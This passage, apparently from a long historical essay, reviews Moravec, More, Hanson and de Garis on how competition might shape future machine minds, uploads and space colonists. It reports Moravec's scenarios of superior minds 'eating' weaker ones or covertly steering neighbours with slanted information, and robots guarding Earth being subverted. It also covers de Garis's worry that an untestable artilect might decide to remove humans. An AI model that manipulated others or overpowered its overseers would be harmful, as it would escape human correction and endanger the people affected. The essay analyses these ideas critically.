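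Moravec had already found small examples of this on Earth. One chapter of *Mind Children* deals with computer viruses and other software "wildlife". According to a reader's review on LibraryThing, he describes a 1972 breakdown of the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, in which a piece of data changed by accident and the altered version infected the whole network. The accident meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection because the altered data differed from the original, its copies kept the alteration, and the altered version was the one that spread. A virus has an author, but after its release it too survives only by spreading.

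Moravec also expected digital wildlife to reproduce sexually, according to LibraryThing, because mixing the parts of two programs would best supply the variety needed to fill every niche. Exchanging parts that already work is a more plausible source of variety in software than random errors, most of which break the program. Such exchange has been rare so far, and new strains of malicious software since 1988 have come mostly from programmers revising their own code.

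### Why foresight would not replace selection

Moravec expected Exes to rebuild themselves more often than they reproduced, which would free them from a limit on ordinary evolution. An animal species has to change by small steps, so it could never suddenly adopt an iron skeleton. An Ex could change its own body and mind the way engineers change their products, using new components or materials but keeping the basic design. Engineers moved radios from vacuum tubes to transistors within decades and kept the superheterodyne circuit, and bridge-builders moved from stone to iron and kept the arch.

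By 1993 Moravec thought that Darwinian selection would "remain the final arbiter", although he had earlier come close to the view that it would hardly matter to robots. In *After Life*, he predicted that culture would "break free of its limiting Darwinian roots". In a passage from *Mind Children* quoted on organism.earth, he wrote that humanity had gained "partial sight" and could use it to guide evolution. His 1993 view gave more weight to how partial that sight was.

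Moravec argued that the most important things around an Ex are other Exes, and that an Ex is worst at predicting beings and interactions more complex than itself. Greater intelligence would not solve this, because its neighbours would be growing more intelligent too. An Ex can build and test a prototype of a new design, but this reveals only the problems that show up quickly. Exes would therefore make mistakes. Those that made one very big mistake, or too many small ones, would die, and the few that happened to choose well would found the next generations.

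An Ex that can't calculate the right answer does better to stick with what has worked. Moravec suggested that each Ex would divide its mind into a detailed design, which it changes often, and a constitution, a core of general principles that it hardly ever changes and deliberately does not question. He compared the two to a nation's laws and its constitution. An Ex might replace all its hardware every year and still keep a rule against breaking contracts, even when its planning programs predict a profit from breaking one. The rule's benefits are spread over so many partners and so much time that no simulation would capture them.

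Constitutions would differ in how aggressive, generous, contented or restless they made an Ex, and in how many offspring it had. An Ex would pass its constitution on to its own rebuilt self and to any colonies that split off from it, and other Exes might adopt parts of it. Some Exes would grow and multiply, while others would die or lose their matter to a neighbour, so the more successful constitutions would become more common over time. Moravec called constitutions "both the DNA and the moral code" of the world after biology.

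Even a very small advantage would spread. Suppose one Ex in a million has a constitution that makes its holders multiply 1 per cent faster per century than the rest. If they copy it accurately, half of all Exes will have it after about 1,400 centuries, which is not much longer than light takes to cross the galaxy.

This account is weak on where new variants come from, because an Ex tries not to change its constitution. Suppose a thousand Exes, each with a different constitution, keep rebuilding themselves but never have offspring or alter their constitutions. If a tenth of them die each century, only one will be left after about 66 centuries, and its constitution will be one of the original thousand. Moravec avoided this outcome by allowing for accidents, borrowing and rare revisions after long study, so constitutions would evolve only as fast as these changes occurred.

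If Exes protected their constitutions well, the first constitutions would last a very long time. Moravec thought ex-companies would start with much of corporate law and ex-humans with ordinary human decency. The voters who wrote the law on Earth might therefore influence space for longer than he implied.

Moravec's doubts about foresight also apply less to constitutions than to designs. If a neighbour's constitution were short, stable and open to inspection, an Ex could read it to learn whether the neighbour was likely to attack, without having to simulate the neighbour in full.

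### When eating a neighbour pays

Moravec gave two reasons to expect ex-humans, or "Exes", to behave decently. Most would not want to become psychopaths, and they would benefit from a good reputation. A human can keep up relationships with about two hundred people, but an Ex could remember billions, much as a credit bureau does. Cheats would therefore find it hard to get partners. "In the land of immortals, reputation is a ponderous force," he wrote. But in the same article, an Ex that fails to keep up with its neighbours is likely to be "eaten", meaning that another Ex takes its matter, energy and useful thoughts for its own purposes.

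Reputation would prevent this if enough trading partners found out and were willing to give up their own gains from the trade in protest. In an example with made-up numbers, a large Ex holds 100 units of matter, each earning 5 per cent a year. It trades with 21 smaller Exes that hold 10 units each, and its trade with each is worth 0.1 units a year to it. If it eats one of them, it gains 0.5 a year from the extra matter and loses 0.1 in trade, a net gain of 0.4. If four of the remaining partners then stop trading with it, that gain disappears, and if five or more stop, it loses overall.

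The large Ex loses no trade by eating a victim that has just arrived from Earth and trades with nobody. Its partners may conclude that it eats strangers but honours its contracts, and they can accept that.

If the large Ex grows to 1,000 units while its neighbours stay the same size, reputation no longer protects the partners either. The 21 neighbours hold 210 units in total, which is probably too little to resist. Eating them all would gain the large Ex 10.5 units a year and lose it 2.1 in trade. On Earth the anti-trust clauses would have split the company long before this, but space has no such clauses. The small Exes could protect themselves by merging or forming an alliance while they were still strong enough, and Moravec expected mergers to be common.

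The 1995 version describes an attack that reputation would do little to prevent. An Ex with a superior understanding of minds could give its neighbours useful information with "subtle slants" that turned them to its own purposes. A neighbour converted this way would have no complaint to pass on, and would probably recommend that Ex to others.

Moravec did not claim that decency would extend to everyone. He thought humans who stayed too long on Earth before becoming Exes might routinely be eaten. In a passage of *Robot* quoted on the Extropian list, a few of them escape in fast starships as "morsels too tiny to be worth pursuit". Others negotiate the terms of their absorption in advance, like graduates meeting company recruiters.

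These passages caused an argument on the list in January 2001. Jim Fehlinger, a member, had written that Moravec "paints some pretty scary pictures". Samantha Atkins replied that the quotations did not show Exes lying in wait for newcomers from Earth. She thought Moravec had only worked out which niches were possible and how Exes might fill them, and that he left room for agreements and contracts. He did, but the contract he described for newcomers sets out how a larger mind will absorb them. To stay independent, a newcomer seems to need either a fast ship or something the larger Exes want to buy.

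### Earning a living in cyberspace

Exes can avoid much of this conflict by moving into empty space, but the share of Exes with access to it keeps falling. The outermost light-year contains about 27 per cent of the settled region's volume when the region's radius is 10 light-years, but only 0.3 per cent when the radius is 1,000 light-years. The Exes further in have neighbours on every side and can grow only by making better use of the matter they already have.

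Moravec told Blair that these crowded Exes would be like white-collar workers, and the ones at the edge like frontiersmen. An Ex in the interior would find a lump of matter more useful as a computer than as a tool, so it would gradually convert its whole body into computing machinery. Its mind would then become software that could move between bodies. The converted region would improve faster than the frontier and eventually overtake it. Moravec described the same sequence for the later chapters of *Robot* in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, where robots sweep into space as colonists and then disappear into "increasingly pure thinking stuff".

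*Pigs in Cyberspace*, which Moravec wrote in 1992, describes life inside such a region. Programs and uploads there have to buy memory and computing time in something like a free market. Some convert raw matter into new computers, and others sell inventions, arrange deals for a commission or run banks. A few make art. Any that cannot cover their costs shrink and disappear, or merge with others. Moravec thought the closest existing parallel was the way companies grow, break up and combine.

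Moravec thought an upload would do badly in this market. He estimated that a human mind takes up 10^15 bits, and that a simulated body with its surroundings takes a thousand times as much. The upload would have to pay for this extra memory because he thought a mind without a body and surroundings would go mad, just as people begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours in a sensory-deprivation tank. It would also be slow, because the computer would have to turn each item of data into something a human can see or touch, such as a book or a treasure chest, and the upload's mind would then have to turn it back into an idea. Moravec compared the upload to a deep-sea diver plodding among acrobatic dolphins.

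To stay solvent, the upload removes its human parts a few at a time. It first replaces the simulated body and the parts of the mind that interpret the senses with a smaller program that supplies only the details it would have noticed. It is still slower than the artificial minds, so it buys some of their programs to replace its own ways of thinking. After enough purchases it is no longer human in any sense, and in the 1995 version Moravec wrote that it "will have become an AI". The upload makes these changes itself because it foresees bankruptcy, and the result is the one that selection would have produced anyway.

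The argument depends on every mind having to work to support itself. An upload that owned enough computers could rent some out and live on the income, as humans on Earth live on their pensions. But the pensioners are safe because voters control the companies, and nobody would protect an upload in cyberspace that way, so its property would be only as secure as its neighbours allowed.

Moravec did not expect space to be short, and he gave figures to show how much room there would be:

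- With 10^18 bits for each person, including a body and surroundings, a city of a million people takes 10^24 bits.
- The solar system contains about 10^56 atoms. If a hundred atoms store one bit, that makes 10^54 bits, enough for 10^30 cities.
- There are only about 10^22 stars in the visible universe, so one solar system could hold far more cities than the universe has stars.
- With 10^11 stars in a galaxy and 10^11 galaxies, the visible universe would have room for 10^52 cities. Moravec wrote 10^51, a slip that makes no difference to his point.

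Almost all of the solar system's atoms are in the Sun, so the plan involves taking the Sun apart. Without the Sun's atoms, the solar system's total falls to roughly 10^27 cities, which is still a hundred thousand times the number of stars.

Running the cities would be much harder than storing them. The 10^30 cities would contain 10^36 people. At the ten trillion operations a second that Moravec then estimated for a brain, they would need 10^49 operations a second. Even if the Sun were still there to power them, each joule of its output would have to supply about 2.5 × 10^22 operations, roughly a hundred billion times what a graphics card of 2025 gets from a joule. Because memory would be plentiful but computing time scarce, the main burden of a simulated body for an upload would probably be processing.

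In the 1995 version, Moravec replaced the atom count with the physicist Jacob Bekenstein's theoretical limit on how much information an object of a given mass and size can contain. The limit for matter the size of a human body is about 10^45 bits. He pointed out that this would be enough for a quadrillion individuals, each with a quadrillion times the capacity of a human mind.

Moravec thought cyberspace would eventually reach Earth. The robots that voters had set to guard the planet would be "helpless", he wrote, against a wave that "subverts their very substance", and the pensions and built-in law would then end. But the wave would record whatever it consumed, so Earth and its people might continue as a simulation, perhaps without noticing the change.

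Moravec also suggested that vast minds would occasionally think about the human past in enough detail to make the people in it live again. He thought that even an infinitesimal share of their attention would replay history so many times that the present moment "almost certainly" belongs to a replay. But in his cyberspace, programs that cannot cover their costs shrink and disappear, so a replay of human history would need either customers or a mind secure enough not to care about the cost.

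## What did Extropian writers expect competition to produce?

When *Extropy* printed Moravec's *Pigs in Cyberspace* in 1993, its readers already had a theory of why a market of competing minds might turn out well. In *Order Without Orderers*, More (1991) had adopted the economist Friedrich Hayek's theory of spontaneous order, meaning an orderly pattern that nobody designed. More's examples include crystals, languages, living things and free markets. He contrasted them with constructed orders such as cars, paintings and computer programs, which somebody planned for a purpose.

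A spontaneous order forms when many separate parts follow the same rules. In a market, the rules are private property rights, which let people use and trade what they own and forbid them to take what others own by force or fraud. If frost destroys half the orange crop, the price of oranges rises, and shoppers and juice makers who never heard about the frost buy fewer, starting with those who can most easily switch to something else. Max More thought no planner could do as well, because statistics are out of date by the time officials compile them, and much of what producers know is tacit, meaning they can use it but can't put it into words.

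Faster computers would not solve the problem of planning an economy, as an essay on the economics website Econlib explains, because the relevant facts keep changing and are scattered among many people. An Extropian could therefore expect minds far cleverer than people and still doubt that any of them could run an economy. Uploading weakens this argument, though, because a planner who copies an upload gets everything the upload knows, including things it could never have explained.

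More thought that evolution and markets work in the same undirected way. He compared people who can't see how life could arise without a god to people who can't see how an economy could work without a government, and suggested that this similarity was why so many Extropians were both atheists and supporters of free markets. Someone who accepts the comparison has little reason to fear an unplanned future, since undirected processes have already produced eyes, languages and wealth. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) lists spontaneous order among the movement's five principles. In it, More wrote that no group of experts could understand and control a whole society, and that people were moving beyond democracy towards a system of independent agents coordinated by the market. Moravec's pension scheme depends on voters being able to tax the robot companies heavily, which is the kind of power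 More hoped would fade.

More also expected competition to become gentler. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or cheat, and a simple program that began by cooperating and then copied its opponent's last move outscored the others. More reasoned that people behave better when they expect to meet again, so those who expect to live for centuries, in a world where anyone can look up their past, would have much less to gain from fraud. Moravec made a similar argument about the reputations of Exes. Neither argument gives much reason to expect good treatment for anyone too weak to be worth dealing with.

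Markets differ from evolution in that the law stops a seller from taking people's money, so she has to offer something they want. Evolution has no such rule, and it has produced parasites such as tapeworms as well as eyes. Max More accepted that a market order breaks down if too many people ignore property rights, and he left open whether protecting those rights requires a state. His theory gives reasons to expect good results from competition under enforced rules, but not from competition without them.

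The engineer Eric Drexler wrote about both destructive and useful competition. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986), which More included in the Extropians' reading list, is about machines that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. In a passage quoted in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, he warned that artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the time could out-compete real plants and cover the Earth in inedible foliage. Artificial bacteria able to eat almost anything could spread like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust within days. These replicators would not have to be intelligent or change between generations, as long as they copied themselves faster than the living things that need the same materials. Drexler also proposed "agoric" computer systems with the programmer Mark Miller, whom *Extropy* interviewed in the same issue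 as *Pigs in Cyberspace*, according to Neural's *Extropy n.2*. In these systems, programs buy memory and processing time. Each program owns its code and data, which others cannot alter, so it can get more memory only by earning the money to pay for it. In both cases the fastest-spreading variants take over, but agoric programs have to be useful to spread.

In the summer of 1996 members of the mailing list argued about whether spontaneous order deserved its place among the principles. Goertzel objected that a complex system can settle into many states, and asked why the one it reaches should be the best. More replied that markets might not produce the best result but produced better ones than any other known system, and that he knew no way to identify a good result except through the free choices of individuals. Another member, Peter McCluskey, doubted that spontaneous orders followed any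 clear rule except that things that reproduce tend to dominate. He suggested that even the US Food and Drug Administration, which More wanted to abolish, might be a spontaneous order, because politicians may have created it by reacting thoughtlessly to headlines about bad drugs.

That August, More decided to drop the principle, partly because it might suggest that Extropians liked every spontaneous order. *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998) replaced it with "Open Society", which favours the rule of law and opposes dangerous concentrations of coercive power. The change concedes a good deal to Goertzel, because it commits Extropians to particular social conditions rather than to whatever order emerges.

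More's reply to Goertzel had another weakness. If the free choices of individuals define a good result, then what counts as good depends on who those individuals are, and competition could change who they are. Hanson had already described in *Extropy* how this might happen.

### An economy of copies

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposed that human-level software would be very hard to write. After nine years in AI research, he thought that computers might well match the brain's power long before anyone could program them to think like a person. Engineers might be able to make uploads in the meantime. Hanson compared this to moving an old program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works. Employers would pay for an upload's human skills because no ordinary program would have them.

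Hanson imagined an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether the world contains more people like her. Training a human for the same job takes more than twenty years from birth, but she can be copied onto a spare computer and the copy can start work at once. If someone offers to pay for a copy, or to lend the copy the price of its computer, she agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. Her copies reason the same way, so they keep copying themselves until lawyers' wages fall to the lowest amount she would accept.

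Wages would fall even if most uploads refused to make low-paid copies of themselves. Suppose lawyers earn $100,000 a year and an upload costs $10,000 a year to run (these figures are illustrative, not Hanson's). Of a thousand uploaded lawyers, 999 will make copies only if each copy earns at least $60,000, but one will accept $12,000. Once the wage drops below $60,000, only she keeps copying. By the time it reaches $12,000, nearly all lawyers are copies of her, and the others must work for the same pay or leave the profession. An upload could do the same in a trade she had never practised by borrowing money to train one copy and then copying the trained version.

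Uploads willing to copy themselves would soon outnumber the rest, even if they were very rare at first. Suppose that in a population of 10,000, one upload and all its copies copy themselves every month, and the others never do. There are 8,192 copiers after thirteen months and 16,384 after fourteen, compared with 9,999 others. After two years, copiers make up more than 99.9 per cent of the population.

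Hanson thought that natural selection also acts on the values of ordinary people, but too slowly to matter much when the world is changing so fast. The Hutterites, a religious group in the United States, had averaged nine children per family for a century, and a minority like that could eventually dominate the population. Uploads, however, could reproduce as fast as factories could build computers for them. Selection would then favour people who think life worth living even when it is short and hard, and lenders would speed this up by seeking them out as the borrowers most likely to repay.

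Hanson expected other values to change too. An upload might send a copy to try something that would probably fail, knowing that if it did, the copy would run out of money and lose its computer. Successful uploads would consider this hardly worse than forgetting what happened at a party. They would rarely raise children, since copying a trained adult would be a better investment. Bostrom later based some of his dystopias on populations like this.

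Hanson argued that uploads who copied themselves just because they liked having many copies would become more numerous for a while, then fall behind in both wealth and population. In the long run, selection would favour families that got the best return on their money, whether they spent it on copies, on training or on leisure that made them more productive. The monthly copiers in the example would have to slow down when nobody would employ another copy or lend it the price of a computer. Hanson therefore expected uploads to give up "frills" but not to become as poor as possible.

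He also calculated that, with computers built from molecular parts, an upload could have a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall and a brain running about 260 times faster than a human one, using about 16 watts. Billions could live in a single high-rise if it had enough power and cooling. A billion would need 16 gigawatts, the output of about sixteen large nuclear reactors.

Hanson's prediction of very low wages is hard to combine with his suggestion that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every job. A million copies of one person could agree to limit their numbers and keep their wages up more easily than a million strangers could, and a few dozen such families might agree among themselves. Hanson expected some families to control copying centrally, and he noted that his argument requires enough willing copiers that they can't conspire to keep wages high. He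 could reply, perhaps rightly, that cartels with dozens of members often break down because each member gains by undercutting the others. But then low wages depend on how well copies can make and enforce agreements as well as on how cheaply they can multiply.

### The people who own the computers

Hanson argued that ordinary people would lose their wages but could still gain, because total wealth would rise, including the value of land, company shares and the uploads' own skills. Someone who owned shares in firms that lent money to uploads would receive part of the uploads' wages as loan repayments, and could "stop working, yet get richer and richer". He advised his readers to prepare by diversifying their savings and, if possible, selling a fraction of their future wages in exchange for shares.

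This does not help people who own only their ability to work. Hanson thought politicians should tax uploads and their copies to compensate the losers, rather than ban or delay the technology. Computers would keep getting cheaper during a delay, so the change would then come more suddenly and give the earliest uploads a larger advantage. He admitted in a footnote that, counted per upload, the tax would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

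The owners would also need the uploads to keep respecting their property. Hanson compared the danger to short people revolting against tall ones. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but they don't, because they have tall friends and know that blond people might be next. He therefore wanted uploads to live, work and trade among ordinary people, and he warned against enslaving them or banishing them to space. Moravec, by contrast, wanted anyone who became much more than human to leave the Earth.

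The comparison with short people leaves out speed and numbers. An upload running 260 times faster than a person would live through most of a year while her human friend lived through a day, and she might have millions of copies who had never met him. Friendship would then do much less to prevent a revolt.

Even if human owners' property were safe, they would become less important. If uploads reinvested more of their income than humans did, the owners could keep getting richer while their share of total wealth shrank, like the people in Moravec's space colonies. Hanson expected this outcome and wrote that people who did not want many copies would leave "a rich but marginalized lineage".

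### Does selection reward efficiency?

In September 1996 the mailing list discussed how much Darwinian reasoning could reveal about superintelligent machines. In *Darwinian Extropy*, Robbins (1996) replied to a post, which he credited to More, that predicted a competitive future in which such machines rapidly used up the asteroids and comets. Robbins, an economist, thought this assumed that selection rewards efficiency in the use of energy and chemicals. If it did, he wrote, nature would never have gone beyond the bacterium. He argued that much of what animals do depends on what their mates find attractive, which differs arbitrarily between peacocks and people. He expected superintelligent minds to be even harder to predict than humans, and their designers to give them good intentions at the start.

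Robbins was right that selection does not favor efficiency for its own sake. A peacock's tail wastes energy but spreads because peahens prefer it, so males that have it leave more offspring. His examples therefore show only that it is hard to guess which traits will succeed. The original prediction depends on only one trait, a tendency to acquire more matter and use it to make more copies, which is useful to almost any replicator.

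Dan Clemmensen raised a more serious difficulty, suggesting that a superintelligence might use up its own star system and then stay there. Matter sent to another star could no longer help it compute at home, and any benefit would come only after an enormous number of computing steps. In his scenario a single superintelligence takes over each star system, so it has no rivals there to push it outwards.

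Hanson answered that a mind so large would have many parts with different values, and that selection would act on how patient they were. Suppose that colonising another star turns one unit of matter into a thousand after 10,000 years, a growth rate of about 0.07 per cent a year (the numbers are illustrative). While growth at home is faster than this, every part should invest there. Once home growth stops, a part that discounts the future by 1 per cent a year still refuses the trip, but one that discounts it by 0.05 per cent accepts. Only the patient part can keep growing, so it eventually dominates. Eugene Leitl, another member, added that a self-copying probe would take a negligible amount of matter from a star system.

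Clemmensen replied that all such minds might have reached the same logical conclusion, that star travel is uneconomic. Hanson answered that what is economic depends on what the decision-maker wants. Selection is one of the few forces that could make preferences converge, he argued, and it favours those who travel. Without some pressure towards conformity, he expected a variety of motives across the universe. This is a good reply if many superintelligences exist, since one traveller is enough to start an expansion. It does not apply if a single superintelligence without internal disagreements controls every place from which a probe could leave, because Lewontin's condition of variation would then fail. Anders Sandberg doubted that a superintelligence would appear out of nowhere, and expected a succession of gradually better minds. Clemmensen expected the first superintelligence to improve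 itself rapidly, which Hanson doubted then and later disputed with Yudkowsky.

### Racing to the next star

Two years later, Hanson (1998) turned the argument about travellers into a mathematical model in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. He credited the idea to a comment by Carl Feynman and used it to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman had suggested that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves, leaving peaceful ones that hardly expand. Both arguments rely on selection, but Sagan and Newman asked which civilisations would survive, while Hanson asked which colonists would be at the edge of settled space.

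In the model, a "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star with its planets, and grows into a colony, which then launches seeds of its own. Colonists choose which oases to aim for, how long to grow before launching, how fast and how far the seeds fly, and how well protected they are against collisions. Waiting longer gives a colony more resources to spend on seeds but delays the next generation. Let R be the colony's resources at launch, C the cost of each seed, and A the number of seeds that must set out for one to arrive. The expected number of arrivals is then

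G = R / (C × A).

If each flight covers a distance x and a time T passes between landings, the lineage advances at an average speed of x/T. Hanson concluded that colonists at the frontier make the choices that maximize x/T while keeping G at 1 or more.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Each colony starts with one unit of resources and grows tenfold every ten years. A seed uses one unit, flies ten light-years at half the speed of light, and has one chance in a thousand of arriving.

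| Years of growth before launch | Seeds launched | Expected arrivals | Years per generation | Distance after 3,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0.1 | 40 | none (the lineage dies out) |
| 30 | 1,000 | 1 | 50 | 600 light-years |
| 40 | 10,000 | 10 | 60 | 500 light-years |

Colonists who wait 40 years have more surviving offspring, but every colony between 500 and 600 light-years from the origin belongs to the 30-year lineage. The slower colonists will find many of those stars occupied when they arrive. If some of the leaders discovered how to launch a little earlier and still replace themselves, they would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until colonists can go no faster, at which point only one seed from each colony survives on average. The frontier colonists need not care about winning a race, because those who prefer to do something else will not be at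 the frontier.

At this frontier, colonies spend nearly all their resources on seeds, and nearly all the seeds perish. Suppose one plain seed in a trillion survives the journey. If a better seed halves the risk along each stretch of the route, a colony needs only a million of them for one to arrive, so it would spend up to a million times as many resources on each. Hanson called the unclaimed stars a commons because nobody can own one before reaching it. A colonist who travels more slowly to save resources therefore loses the star to someone who doesn't.

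Hanson compared the expansion to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists would use the resources that supported fast growth and abandon the rest, including most starlight and gas. He therefore suggested that a colonisation wave might already have passed through our part of space and missed the Earth. If so, astronomers might eventually find a distant "wall" of new colonies, unusually few nearby resources that support rapid growth, or debris from failed seeds.

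The model assumes that nothing travels faster than light, that technology has stopped improving, that colonies differ in their values and decide independently, and that the frontier has moved far enough for selection among colonists to take effect. Wei Dai, a member of the mailing list, questioned the assumption that nobody could enforce property rights in empty stars, and proposed that neighbouring colonists could police one another. Hanson replied that property rights would matter only if they slowed the expansion, and that catching anyone who then slipped ahead would take resources that grew roughly exponentially with the lead.

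Hanson also assumed that colonists who fall behind the frontier keep the pioneers' values, which is the weakest part of his model. In 1998 a correspondent objected that mutant "squatters" would soon follow the pioneers and settle down. Hanson answered that this sounded plausible but he had not modelled it. In the paper he allowed that slower waves of colonists might use what the first wave had left. A second wave moving at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would have settled about half the first wave's volume (0.79³ ≈ 0.49). The squatters do not affect his prediction about the frontier, but they make it hard to explain a quiet galaxy as what remains after the first wave has passed, because someone should by now be using the resources it left.

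Squatters also affect how bleak the outcome would be. Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) discussed how large an advantage "Locusts", who only want to expand, would have over "Eudaimonians", who want to fill star systems with happy people. In the example above, colonists who set aside a tenth of their resources for good lives would need about five and a half more months of growth to launch a thousand seeds. That would slow them by less than 1 per cent, but after a hundred generations they would arrive 46 years late and lose any star that both sides want. Eudaimonians could avoid any delay by launching first and then building with the slow-growing resources that pioneers abandon. But they would need to keep their goal through many generations of acting almost exactly like Locusts.

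*Space races* raises the further objection that selection needs many generations to work. Hanson's settlers move between nearby stars, but probes might fly much further before stopping. Crossing 100,000 light-years takes 10,000 generations if each flight covers ten light-years, but only ten generations if each covers 10,000 light-years. Ten generations leave little time for the slower strategies to disappear, so the founders' choices could matter more than competition.

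### Hanson's later views

Hanson (2008) kept the frontier argument but stated its main condition more clearly. He wrote that our descendants' behaviour in space would depend on how strongly they coordinated during a crucial era. Genes cooperate within a body and animals within a tribe, but there is little coordination on larger scales, so biologists can predict the behaviour of living things from selection. If our descendants agreed on rules before they spread out, and could enforce them, the frontier argument's prediction would no longer follow.

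In 1998 Hanson argued that a region could look untouched after colonists had passed through it. In 2021 he and three co-authors published a model of "grabby" civilisations, which expand quickly and visibly change the regions they control. In this model such a civilisation would be hard to miss, so the empty sky is evidence that none has reached us.

Hanson expanded his upload scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), named after his word for a brain emulation. It keeps the main steps of his 1994 article, including cheap copying, wages close to the cost of running a mind, and a workforce descended from a small number of people. Hanson still defended the assumption that uploads would arrive before other forms of human-level AI. In a talk on the book, he reported asking AI researchers with at least twenty years' experience how far their field had come in that time. They typically said 5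 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

Progress since then has been much faster than Hanson estimated. By 2026 AI programs were drafting contracts and writing software, and nobody had uploaded a human brain. His estimate assumed a steady rate and could not allow for a change of method, such as the turn to large neural networks. He had, however, written in a 1994 footnote that existing hardware might already be fast enough for a slow AI contract lawyer.

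Part of Hanson's economic argument also applies to such programs, because a trained program is cheap to copy and will compete with people for the same work. But an upload starts with human wants and accepts a wage only if it makes life worth living, so Hanson's argument needed selection to bring wages down. An ordinary program has no minimum wage unless its makers give it one, and its owner collects what it earns. In 1994 Hanson compared owning loyal human-level AIs to owning a hundred slaves, each as skilled as their owner, and concluded that the owner would have hardly any reason to work. Whether uploads or AI came first, he advised people to own something besides their ability to earn a wage.

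## Why did de Garis expect a war over building artilects?

Moravec and Hanson expected competition among machines or copied minds to shape the distant future. De Garis expected a war before then, between people who wanted to build artilects and people who would kill to prevent it. He based this forecast partly on a premise drawn from his own laboratory work, that nobody could know how an artilect would treat human beings.

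### How he bred circuits

In *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) described the networks he bred for his doctorate. Each had 16 artificial neurons, and every neuron sent signals to all 16, itself included, which made 256 connections. Each connection had a weight, a number between −1 and +1 that multiplied the signal passing through it. Each weight took 8 bits, so a string of 2,048 bits described the whole network.

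De Garis started with 100 random strings and scored each by how far the network it encoded made a pair of simulated stick legs walk. He then ran the same cycle of copying, mutation and recombination that he later used in CAM-Brain. There are about 10^616 possible strings of that length, so he could not have tried them all.

De Garis then evolved a separate network, or module, for each behaviour of his simulated four-legged creature, and other modules that detected signals or chose between actions. He thought a large enough collection could be called an "artificial brain", but a dozen modules already slowed his computer noticeably. In 1992 an engineer told him about chips that can be rewired with a string of bits. He realised that the string could serve as the genome, so circuits could evolve in the chip itself at electronic speed.

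De Garis waited several more years for a machine. The three-dimensional version of his cellular automaton needed about 60,000 handwritten rules, too many for the chips of the time, so a German student, Felix Gers, designed a much simpler one. Michael Korkin, an engineer in Colorado, built the CAM-Brain Machine to run it in hardware, and the first one reached Kyoto in 1999. *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* reports that the machine could evolve a module of about 1,000 neurons in about a second, compared with the minute de Garis had hoped for in 1996.

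By 2001 there were four CAM-Brain Machines, each with room for 64,000 modules and about 75 million neurons. That was a thirteenth of the billion neurons de Garis had promised for that year, though he reasonably pointed out that people had laughed at the promise in 1993. No brain filled the machine's capacity, and *Early experiments on the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* (de Garis, De Penning and colleagues, 2001) still reported some of the first trials on the hardware. The team evolved modules one at a time, for tasks such as detecting whether a line was moving up or down. Some modules did not evolve, and de Garis called the work "a black art".

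The machine could evolve 64,000 modules in about 18 hours, at one second each. But a person had to define the task for every module and then wire the modules together. Defining the tasks would take 32 years at one task an hour, 2,000 hours a year. In his profile *Hugo de Garis*, Goertzel described a related problem. The machine needed an exact specification of which outputs a network should give for which inputs, and he doubted that skills such as dealing with other minds could be specified that way.

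Starlab, the Brussels laboratory that employed de Garis, went bankrupt in 2001. In 2008 he was starting a project in China to build a brain from 15,000 evolved modules, less than a quarter of the number the earlier machine could hold.

### Why nobody could vouch for an artilect

An engineer who designs a circuit can usually predict how it will respond to an untried input, but someone who evolves a circuit knows only how it scored in tests. More testing can reduce the uncertainty. If a household robot gets through 3,000 randomly chosen situations without hurting anyone, its testers can be 95 per cent confident that it would hurt someone in fewer than about one in 1,000 situations of the same kind. But the result does not cover new kinds of situation, and a machine far cleverer than its testers would meet many of those.

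De Garis expected engineers to grow artilects from an artificial equivalent of DNA, much as an embryo grows. He thought the way this code developed into a finished mind would be too complex to predict, so engineers would have to evolve good codes, as he had evolved good circuits. He concluded that people would have to give up hope of fully understanding artilects.

In his essay written in May 1989, de Garis supposed that even after an artilect had passed every test, its random experiments on itself might alter its "moral circuits". If materials then ran short, it might decide to remove the species that used the most. People kill mosquitoes and cattle without thinking it wrong, and he saw no reason why a much greater intellect should feel differently about killing people. He therefore thought Asimov's Laws of Robotics were useless for machines that modify themselves at random.

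These reasons show that people could not be certain of an artilect's goodwill, but do not show that it would probably be hostile. De Garis gave no probability of hostility and doubted that anyone could calculate one. His own forecasts also weaken the premise. He hoped that neuroscience would eventually produce an "intelligence theory" that would explain in terms of circuits why Einstein was cleverer than most people and let engineers design minds without copying the brain. De Garis did not consider that engineers who understood minds that well might also be able to design a kind one, or at least recognise an unkind one.

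The premise has held up better than the machine that inspired it. Developers of the leading AI systems of 2026 used an automatic procedure, though not de Garis's evolutionary method, to adjust billions of weights until the systems scored well. They cannot reliably work out from the weights what a system will do.

### From the laboratory to the war

In the *AI Magazine* article *What If AI Succeeds?*, de Garis (1989) predicted that within a generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as the human brain, and that within another generation researchers would know how to use them in a brainlike way. He asked for a world conference on what he called the "artilect debate".

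By 2001 de Garis expected electronic components to shrink enough to store one bit on each atom by about 2020. In *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper with the same title as his book, he estimated that a hand-held object built this way could switch about 10^40 bits a second. He put the brain's rate at 10^16 by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections each and 10 signals a second, so the artilect would be 10^24 times faster.

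Commercial memory chips were still far from storing one bit per atom in 2020. De Garis also acknowledged in the same paper that speed is not intelligence, writing that the best supercomputers were close to the brain's processing rate but far from human intelligence. But the war he expected does not depend on these numbers. People might fight over a machine only modestly cleverer than themselves if they believed it could soon overpower them.

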